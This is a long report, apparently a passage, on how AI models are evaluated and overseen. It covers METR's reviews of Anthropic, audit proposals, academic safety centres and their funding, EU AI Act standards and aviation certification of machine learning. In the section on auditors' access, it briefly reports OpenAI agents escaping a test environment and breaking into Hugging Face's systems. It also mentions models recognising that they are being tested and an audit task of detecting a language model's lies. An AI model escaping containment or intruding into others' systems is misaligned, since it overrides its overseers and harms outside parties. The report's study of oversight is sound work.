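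An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability no longer holds once a successor gains that ability, while an argument based on working safeguards may last longer. METR's agreement therefore gives little reassurance about more capable models.

The review was also limited, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

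METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz, the assessment estimated that AI made this research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers. METR could report its conclusions and confirm that it had seen the evidence, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

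METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic released version 5.2 four days later without declaring that threshold crossed, a decision Mowshowitz disputes.

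### The case for and against voluntary testing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every leading developer to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in Japanese).

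Developers can arrange outside testing without waiting for a law and adjust it as models change. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, OpenAI supplied a corrected version within a week of the preliminary findings. Testers also need to see trade secrets and dangerous abilities, which companies share more readily with people they have chosen.

That choice worries critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR from work on Anthropic. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor and has only its agreement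 with the company to rely on.

The record so far supports the complaint about authority more than the one about independence. METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic would not have wanted. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, METR said that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. But METR can't make a developer run a missing test or delay a release. METR agreed in each of its later 2026 reviews that the current risk was low, so nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR said that a model was too dangerous to release.

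Testing is no longer entirely voluntary. Anthropic uses outside evaluators as part of a framework for complying with a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Proposals for independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a system closer to financial auditing. Independent experts would check a developer's safety and security claims using private information, and would examine the whole company, including models that it uses internally and has not released. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

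- Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for all advanced developers.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's own statements. The most advanced developers should reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically possible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

METR's October review was a modest check by this standard, because it relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. The November assessment came closer to level 2.

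Each audit would list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when they no longer held, such as after a major update. That would suit models that change every few weeks. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies, would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

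Who should pay the auditor is unresolved. If the company pays, the auditor has a reason to be lenient in order to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of these researchers work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Audits would also be limited by the weaknesses of the tests, because even an auditor with complete access can't confirm that a model is safe if nobody knows whether it recognised the test.

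Members of the US Congress want to give the government some of the authority that private evaluators lack. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions.

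Anthropic drafted its own version of the FRONTIER Act, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's draft stronger in some respects and weaker in others, and objects that it would override many state laws. The three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

A regulator with the power to block a release would still need to decide what evidence justifies blocking one. The thresholds in current system cards are too vague for that, since a company could dispute almost any reading of them in court. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not begin until 18 months after it passed, and OpenAI would release about seven more models in that time at its recent pace.

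## What do academic research centres contribute, and how independent are they?

AI companies choose or control many of the people who test their models. University researchers may be more independent, since most of them don't sell the products and they are usually free to publish. But their research centres also rely on companies for money, data and access to systems. How much this reliance matters depends on what a centre produces and who pays for it.

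| Centre | Main products | Main funding | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | Algorithms, open software, courses, a textbook | Government agencies, companies, charities | Researchers, students, engineers |
| Centre for Assuring Autonomy, York | Guidance on safety cases, training | Lloyd's Register Foundation | Developers, safety engineers, regulators |
| TEF-Health, Europe | Tests and regulatory advice for individual products | EU and national governments | Small health technology companies |

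### Algorithms, guidance and test services

The Stanford Center for AI Safety develops methods that others can apply. Its co-directors include Clark Barrett, who worked on the verification tool Reluplex, and Mykel Kochenderfer, who proposed ACAS X. Its *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for companies, lists more than 16 affiliated faculty members in seven departments and more than 30 graduate students.

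MIT Press scheduled the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer and colleagues, for publication on 10 November 2026. Penguin Random House says the book is for advanced undergraduates and graduate students and includes code for the algorithms. Stanford also teaches a course called "Validation of Safety-Critical Systems". Kochenderfer warns in Stanford University's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* that simulation can only contribute to a safety case, because a simulator may always leave something out.

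York's main product is guidance, including AMLAS for learned components and SACE for complete systems. Anyone can use it for free. The centre also teaches a master's module on the safety of autonomous systems. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* puts the charity's grant at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028.

TEF-Health works on individual products. TEF-Health's *About* describes a 60-million-euro network of 52 partners in 10 countries, including universities, hospitals and testing organisations. Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, coordinates it. The project runs from January 2023 to December 2027, according to EBRAINS's *TEF-Health*, but the project's coordinator, Petra Ritter, said in slides for a July 2026 webinar that it would continue beyond 2027.

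It is one of four such European facilities, which together cost more than 220 million euros. The European Commission says the other three cover farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. All four accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, on a scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). They can also support regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises tests of a new product.

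### How a method becomes a product

A method often starts with a sponsor's problem and takes years to reach a standard, a service or a company. AMLAS and Stanford's method for estimating failure probability took different routes:

| Stage | AMLAS | Stanford's failure-probability method |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A Lloyd's Register Foundation review called for work on robotics and autonomous systems | Xwing wanted evidence about its runway detector |
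| Published method | Guidance in February 2021 | Paper in 2023 |
| Trial | Projects in medicine, driving and wildfire detection | 999 simulated runway images |
| Teaching or software | A software tool in May 2022 | A course and textbook on this and related problems |
| Wider use | A regulator's list of suggested guidance in October 2025 | A company co-founded by the method's lead author in 2025 |

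York tests its ideas with outside partners. The foundation has paid for 26 demonstration projects, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all*. The centre reports that in January 2025 it showed regulators and industry its safety work on a robotic arm for dismantling nuclear sites. Its staff also contributed to a draft British standard for validating AI in healthcare.

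The company in the table is Valgo. According to Y Combinator's *Valgo*, it uses simulation to estimate the losses that autonomous trucks and robots will cause, and sells the estimates to insurers, who have almost no past claims to work from. Two of its three founders, Robert Moss and Sydney Katz, co-wrote the Stanford textbook, and Katz also teaches the course. Imperial College London's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* describes a similar spin-out, which sells verification methods developed in the university's computing department.

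### Being used and changing a decision

A centre's own web page is weak evidence that its methods matter in practice. The University of York's *Seeking safety in autonomous systems* says that AMLAS helped engineers demonstrate confidence in a satellite system for detecting wildfires. It also quotes a Bosch engineer praising the guidance, but the quotation doesn't mention any Bosch product assured with it.

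Evidence from outside York is more convincing. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, issued a notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), that lists AMLAS among four sources of guidance applicants may consider. England's National Health Service has published a supplement on using AMLAS in healthcare. A safety engineer from the defence company Thales was due to speak at a conference in April 2026 about aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS, according to UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026).

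These sources show that people outside York take AMLAS seriously, but none shows that it led anyone to approve, delay or reject a system. The military regulator doesn't require AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues list larger real-world deployments as future work.

TEF-Health's *Impact* reports 346 services on offer, 158 contracts for services and 100 organisations served. Of the organisations whose size is known, 95% are small or medium-sized. Products rose by an average of 0.9 readiness levels per service. But a contract counts once it is signed, and the figures don't show how many products failed a test or became safer. Some services also have little to do with safety. The examples in TEF-Health (2026) include a trial of hospital purchasing software as well as a clinical evaluation of a powered arm support.

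The case of CardioAI, software that helps clinicians interpret heart recordings, shows how hard it is to identify the effect of such help. The product was already at an advanced stage, but the notified body (the organisation that assesses medical devices under EU law) had raised points that the company needed to answer, and auditors had found faults in the company's quality management. Instituto Pedro Nunes, a technology institute founded by the University of Coimbra, revised the documents and helped resolve the audit findings through TEF-Health.

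CardioAI then received the CE marking it needed for sale in Europe. The help may well have made this possible or sped it up, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. Better documents can expose a real fault in a product or describe an unchanged product more clearly.

The strongest example of university work affecting a deployment decision is ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped to design and to test in simulation. The record for adaptive stress testing is less clear. Lee and colleagues reported the failures they found to the ACAS X developers but don't identify any resulting change to the system.

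Timing can also make a study look more influential than it was. Epic released a better sepsis model after the University of Michigan's critical study, but had started work on it before the study appeared. The silent trial in Toronto had a smaller but clearer influence, because its results led the researchers to retrain their kidney model.

### What company members pay for

Companies can join the Stanford Center for AI Safety for $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year. Members at the cheapest level are invited to events and have their logo displayed. The middle level adds help with recruiting students and involvement in one research theme. Top-level members can take part in two themes and support a named project or scholar. The centre's *Industry Affiliates Program* says that members at the upper two levels can send a visiting scholar for another $75,000.

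The Stanford Center for AI Safety's brochure promises top-level members "direct influence on research direction", including a role in defining flagship projects. It also tells companies that a connection with the centre signals to regulators, customers and the public that they are committed to responsible AI. Under earlier terms, the highest-paying members also sat on the centre's board of advisers, but the 2026 list of benefits doesn't include a seat.

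The centre has rules that limit this influence. It shares all results from members' funding with the public and releases its software as open source. Members can ask for extra money to support a particular area or professor, but the programme's director decides how to allocate it.

These rules make it harder for a member to suppress an unwelcome result, but they don't prevent it from influencing which questions get studied. Suppose a driverless truck company pays for research on joining a motorway. The centre will publish the results, good or bad, but perhaps nobody will study how the trucks behave near a stopped ambulance. Unrestricted funding reduces this risk. The Stanford AI Lab, a separate group at the university, asks its corporate members for $250,000 a year in unrestricted funding.

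The safety centre's listed sponsors include the driverless truck company Torc Robotics, Accenture, Ford, Siemens and IBM, along with two US government agencies and two charitable funders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list, but one affiliated professor also works for the chipmaker NVIDIA, and another previously worked at Anthropic. The brochure doesn't break down income, so outsiders can't tell how much the centre depends on any one sponsor.

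York's position is simpler because its main funder is a charity that doesn't make the systems York's guidance covers. But York's researchers still have an interest in the success of their method, so independent evaluations, such as the one by Borg and colleagues, are especially valuable.

TEF-Health runs mostly on public money, but its clients are the companies whose products it tests. Its headline measure of success is progress towards the market, so finding that a product should not be sold does not count as a success.

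### Whether funding changes the findings

The best evidence that funding affects results comes from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies with no industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. It also cites a study of medical trials in which positive results were more common when the lead researchers had financial ties to the company. This could be partly because companies choose to fund trials of promising products.

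Industry funding can bias research even when no one is dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it. Those researchers then publish more and win promotion, so their approach spreads. A carmaker could bias validation research this way by funding only teams whose simulators leave out bad weather.

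Choices in the analysis can also introduce bias. When Meta's own researchers studied the benefits of Facebook for well-being, they accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1 as significant. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Meta and outside researchers used a stricter method to study possible harms during the 2020 US election, correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction raised the *p*-value for one result, a lower vote for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, from 0.015 to 0.076, so it no longer counted as significant. Correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice, but Meta should have tested the benefits just as strictly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw mainly on social media, so their examples don't show how common such bias is in AI validation.

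Ties to industry are common. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a study in which a large majority of the computer science faculty had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. It also reports that five of the 17 people who wrote an article on AI policy had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose. Excluding everyone with a tie would leave few experts. Brundage and colleagues point out that many specialists in advanced AI own shares in the companies an auditor would have to examine.

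Spin-outs create another conflict of interest, because researchers who own part of a company can profit when people trust their method. Valgo's customers provide some protection against this. An insurer loses money if an estimate of losses is too low, so it has a stronger reason to want an accurate answer than a developer paying for tests of its own product.

### Dependence on access

Even researchers who take no money from a developer may need its permission to do their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) say in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model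 involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tested whether auditors can make up for limited access in other ways. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

| Audit task | What helped most |
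|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detect a developer who swaps the model's answer for its answer to another input | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detect lies by a language model | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger auditing network |

A university team with little access could therefore still do a useful fairness audit if it had enough queries and computing power, but it would be in a much weaker position if it suspected the developer of tampering with the answers. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had trained, and the third used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Auditing a leading commercial model could require quite different amounts of access and data.

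### Why work with companies at all?

Universities that avoid industry can end up testing the wrong systems. The Michigan researchers ran their accelerated driving tests on the open-source system Autoware, so we can learn a lot from their results about the test method but very little about Waymo. By contrast, the FAA gave Lee and colleagues the prototypes of ACAS X, so they could look for failures before its release.

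Companies also have records of how people use their products. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts worried about the rigour and neutrality of industry research but valued its deployment data and skilled researchers. One expert suggested that companies doing risky research should work in a more academic way. The experts were giving opinions rather than measuring the quality of industry research, but the need for real data is hard to dispute.

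Three safeguards can reduce the risks of working together:

- **Disclosure.** Researchers should report funding, jobs, shares and limits on access. This lets readers judge the work more carefully, but it doesn't correct a biased study.
- **Freedom to publish.** The contract should guarantee this before anyone knows the results, and a company's right to protect trade secrets should not extend to the conclusions.
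- **Separate testers.** People who designed a system, or helped its developer to prepare for approval, should not also decide whether it is safe.

Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing and European aviation certification already require independence, as does AEF-1, an early standard for evaluating advanced AI models. They accept that the shortage of experts may sometimes justify exceptions, but want auditors to explain and disclose them.

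Freedom to publish is less useful when a testing service promises confidentiality. TEF-Health shows its clients' countries only in broad bands so that nobody can identify the companies, and it publishes "success stories" about individual products. It could also publish how many products failed each kind of test, without naming them. Hospitals would then learn far more about the value of the tests, and the companies would still be protected.

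### Jobs that need other organisations

Universities are poorly placed to test every new release of a product. Academics advance their careers more by developing new methods than by repeating tests, and students leave when they finish their degrees. Public testing networks can also be slow. TEF-Health says applicants to one Portuguese programme may wait up to 45 working days for a decision. A French data analysis service offered through TEF-Health takes up to 60 days. By comparison, SecureBio had only 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra and report on it.

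Formal inspection also needs an organisation whose competence and impartiality someone else has checked. TEF-Health can help a company prepare, but a notified body still has to assess a product such as CardioAI. The network planned to establish links with notified bodies in 2026 and 2027. In Britain, much of the work to create a profession of AI assessors is happening outside universities. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes a government-backed group that will write a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills assessors need.

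Someone also has to bear the cost if an assessor approves a dangerous system. A university that certified products could face claims for injuries, whereas one that publishes a method doesn't normally take responsibility for every product tested with it. Insurance may be hard to find. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

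Finally, safety software needs maintenance for as long as people rely on its results. York's current grant runs to 2028, and Stanford's company memberships renew annually, though the centre prefers a three-year commitment. The ACAS X standard needed revision within about five years. A standards committee can keep a standard up to date, but a verification tool needs paid engineers who can still fix bugs ten years later.

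## Where does research evidence fall short of what regulators require?

A university can show that a test method works, but a regulator must decide whether a company may sell a particular product. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to set out what evidence that decision requires. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems, which require testing before sale, apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

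### What the AI Act requires

The Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education or biometric identification. The same applies to a system that is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check under EU law. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and clarified that a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

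Suppose a company wants to sell a program that reads chest scans. The Act calls the company a provider and requires it to:

- identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the program against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors
- reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions
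- keep records, inform users and make human oversight possible.

The provider also needs written procedures for developing and monitoring the program (a quality management system) and a conformity assessment before sale. Providers of most stand-alone systems can do this assessment themselves.

| System | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for hiring, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
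| Stand-alone biometric systems | The provider if it fully follows harmonised standards, otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in aircraft, cars and machinery | Whoever the separate rules for each sector name | Depends on the sector (2 August 2028 for machinery) |

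The stop-sign detector is in the last group. The Act's requirements will apply to it only through vehicle rules, which the EU has not yet adapted.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether standards were available. The Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the rules could now apply before companies have standards to follow.

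There could also be too few assessors. Notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. That period ends about six months before the rules for those products apply, so these bodies will need a separate designation under the Act by then.

### One finished standard out of ten areas

The Act doesn't define an appropriate level of accuracy. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if a company follows one that has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission explains that the authorities then have to prove otherwise.

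The Commission requested standards in ten areas. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to become a harmonised standard. It gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company can follow good procedures for documents and supervision and still build an inaccurate scan reader, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

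*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists most of the other standards as drafts in July. The standards for accuracy and robustness, which matter most to testers, are the furthest behind. Older plans covered both in prEN 18229-2, but that draft now deals with transparency. Work on a separate accuracy standard began only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute.

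| Subject | Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | Project began in August |
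| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project began in August |

EN 18286 took about a year to get from public comment to legal effect. At that pace, a draft standard on accuracy would have to go out for comment around the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027.

### The dispute over speed

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work in October 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes how a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the usual working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry went well, the organisations would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version.

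Several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The Commission supported the process and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

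The critics have a strong case on accuracy and robustness. A company that follows a weak standard is still legally presumed to comply, so a mistake in a rushed standard could protect poor products until the next version. The Commission can reduce this risk by refusing to cite a weak standard, but that would leave companies without one when the rules take effect.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow the committee's work. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that the committee's agendas, minutes and membership were not public. The Ombudsman called these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in November 2026 she asked the Commission to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the minutes would at least let university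 researchers see which test methods the committee had rejected, and why.

### Why aviation's software rules don't fit learned weights

Aviation has had detailed software rules for decades. Under the main standard, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For example, they would trace the requirement "warn the pilot below 500 feet" to a line of code that compares the altitude with 500 feet. Testers then check that their tests exercise the code. If no requirement explains a line, the developers have to justify or remove it.

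A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the network's behaviour depends on the learned weights. Engineers can't point to a requirement that accounts for one weight being 0.37 and another −1.2. A single test image may run almost every line of the code, so complete code coverage doesn't show whether the network can detect an obstacle in fog.

The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about the agency's work on machine learning, says that assuring machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that developers can't separate a model's behaviour from its data and learning process. Developers can, for example, trace a requirement about fog to the foggy pictures in the training set and then to the test results. This record shows only what the network could have learned, so developers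 still need to test what it did learn.

### How the aviation authorities are responding

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which turn the AI Act's high-risk requirements into a general framework for aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026 to add this framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work did not mention this second proposal.

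EASA also published a proposed third edition of its guidance in June 2026. Its approach depends on how much a system does by itself:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

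In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) identifies the same difficulty with systems that learn instead of following a design. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* proposes activities that could become part of a certification process. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews current methods and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

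Much now depends on a joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee began work in 2019 and includes companies, authorities and a university. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told the FAA that they aimed to publish it in June 2026. It was still a draft in early December, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and a separate report on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. After the standard is published, regulators will still have to accept it as a way of meeting their rules.

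### Five gaps between research and the rules

| Gap | What regulators require | Who is working on it |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed pass mark | Appropriate accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk | CEN and CENELEC, through the accuracy standard |
| Test data may not match real use | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | CEN and CENELEC, through the data standard, and EASA's MLEAP research project |
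| Model results don't settle system safety | Evidence linked to the safety assessment of the whole system | SAE and EUROCAE, the international committee SC 42, and York through SACE |
| Systems change after approval | A new assessment after a substantial change | The European Commission, and the FDA for medical devices |
| Assessors can't rely on research tools | Traceable records, and qualified tools where nobody checks the output | EASA, and the organisers of the VNN-COMP verification competition |

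### No agreed pass mark

Researchers can measure how often a system fails, but those measurements don't determine how many failures are acceptable. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest scan and 20 of them have the disease. One program catches 85% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people, so it misses 3 cases and raises 49 false alarms. Another catches 95% and clears 85%, so it misses 1 case and raises 147 false alarms. The better choice depends on how much harm a late diagnosis does compared with an unnecessary follow-up test.

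The new accuracy standard may not specify how accurate a system must be. The related European standards apply to every sector, and no single accuracy figure could suit both software that reads medical scans and software used in hiring. The standard could still set out how providers should choose an accuracy measure and report its uncertainty.

Until someone sets a pass mark for each use, a provider that assesses itself also chooses the mark. Comparing a new system with an existing one gives a firmer basis for setting it, as it did when regulators compared ACAS X with TCAS. For an AI system that reads scans, researchers could measure how well radiologists do on the same scans, and health authorities could use those results to set a minimum.

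### Test data that don't match use

The Act requires data that suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A developer can meet this requirement for known customers but may not know who will buy the product next year. External validation gives some evidence, but results at one hospital can be a poor guide to results at another, as they were for Epic's sepsis model.

Even a large test may not provide useful evidence about small groups of patients. Suppose a test of 5,000 patients includes 100 from a minority group, 10 of whom have the disease. Even if the program detects all 10 cases, its true sensitivity for that group could be as low as 74%.

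Testers also need to know which group each person belongs to, but EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. The 2026 amendment lets providers use such data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must delete the data afterwards. This removes a legal obstacle, but patients who were never in the records will still be missing from the test data.

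EASA's MLEAP project studied how to judge whether data are complete and representative. Such methods can check a data set against stated operating conditions, but they can't identify conditions that nobody anticipated.

### From an aircraft's target to a model's target

Machine-learning papers usually report how a model performs on individual images, while an aviation regulator wants to know how often the aircraft will be in danger. One example of how engineers connect the two is a hypothetical emergency system that brakes a taxiing aircraft when a neural network detects an obstacle in the camera image.

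Aviation rules set stricter limits for worse failures. Suppose the engineers class a collision at taxiing speed as "major", which limits it to about one in 100,000 flight hours. An obstacle gets in the way once every 100 flight hours, and the pilots fail to notice one in ten. If *m* is the share of those unnoticed obstacles that the braking system misses, the target requires:

(1/100) × (1/10) × *m* ≤ 1/100,000

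The system must therefore miss no more than one obstacle in 100. The camera, computer and brakes can also fail, so the engineers allow the network only half of that, or one miss in 200 obstacles.

They then need a target for each picture. Suppose the camera takes five pictures before it is too late to brake, and the system brakes if the network finds the obstacle in any of them. If the errors are independent, the network can miss up to 34% of pictures and still meet the target, because 0.34⁵ is just under 1 in 200. If low sun makes it fail on all five pictures or none, it can miss only 0.5% of them. A network that misses 10% of pictures easily meets the target if its errors are independent, but misses far too many obstacles if they always occur together.

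The calculation makes testing more practical. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one obstacle in 200, the network must detect about 600 independent obstacles without a miss. Testing the whole aircraft against its target would take about 300,000 flight hours without a collision.

But the model's target is valid only if the assumptions behind it hold. If pilots start to rely on the system and miss half of the obstacles, the network can be allowed only one miss in 1,000. The aircraft could then be unsafe even if the model met its original target. Engineers would also need a limit on false alarms, because sudden braking can injure passengers.

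This is why EASA suggests that authorities ask how test evidence connects to the safety assessment and whether the expected human role is realistic. York's SACE guidance gives engineers a way to structure the whole argument, and SC 42 is preparing documents on AI and functional safety, which deals with dangerous equipment failures. The figures for a particular aircraft have to come from airport records and tests with pilots, because none of this work can supply them.

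### Changes after approval

Under the AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Providers of some systems that continue to learn can avoid this by describing the changes in advance and including them in the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work in a similar way.

Deciding when retraining a network counts as a substantial change is hard, because a network can make new errors even as its average score improves. Suppose a retrained detector corrects 40 old mistakes on 10,000 pictures and makes 10 new ones. Its accuracy rises by 0.3 percentage points, but all 10 new mistakes could involve children. Testers should therefore compare the two versions picture by picture.

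Conservative Bayesian inference can help assessors decide how much of the old evidence still counts, but Mirto and colleagues found little research on this problem for AI agents.

The Act's transition rules could make the problem worse. If a design is already on the market before the high-risk rules apply, its provider can keep selling it without meeting those rules, but must comply fully after a significant design change. A provider that finds a weakness may therefore have a reason not to fix it, although other product laws may still require a correction.

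The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale, including a voluntary template. The original Act would have made a template compulsory. Flexibility helps because the products vary widely, but records in different formats will make it harder for researchers to compare failures across products.

### Tools that an assessor can't rely on

An assessor who accepts a computer-generated proof or simulation result also has to trust the program that produced it. In aviation, tool qualification means gathering evidence that a development or testing tool works as intended. EASA says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the level of qualification should match the risk.

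Few research tools come with the evidence regulators require. Most of the programs in the 2026 neural network verification competition gave at least one faulty answer. Researchers also change their code often, but an assessor may need to repeat a result years later with the same network, property, software version and settings. A university gains little academic credit for keeping the records that make this possible.

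The separate proof checker that the competition's organisers have suggested could solve part of the problem. The verification tool would write out each step of its proof, and a much simpler program would check them. Developers would then need to qualify only the checker, and could keep improving the verification tool.

Simulators are harder to validate because no equivalent check exists for a simulated street or patient. Developers have to compare the simulator with real tests and state where the two agree.

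### The National Academies' diagnosis

In 2025, the US National Academies committee traced these gaps to a broader mismatch between safety engineering, which works from specifications, and machine learning, which works from examples. It therefore wanted engineers to design the whole system to cope with mistakes by the learned part.

The committee's approach directs research towards backup systems, ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, and test data specified by people other than the developers. In the braking example, researchers might add radar and study how often the radar and the camera miss the same obstacle.

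This approach is more promising than trying to perfect the network, because it can use parts that engineers already know how to verify. It would help most with system safety and unrepresentative data, but it can't provide a pass mark.

### What regulatory sandboxes can add

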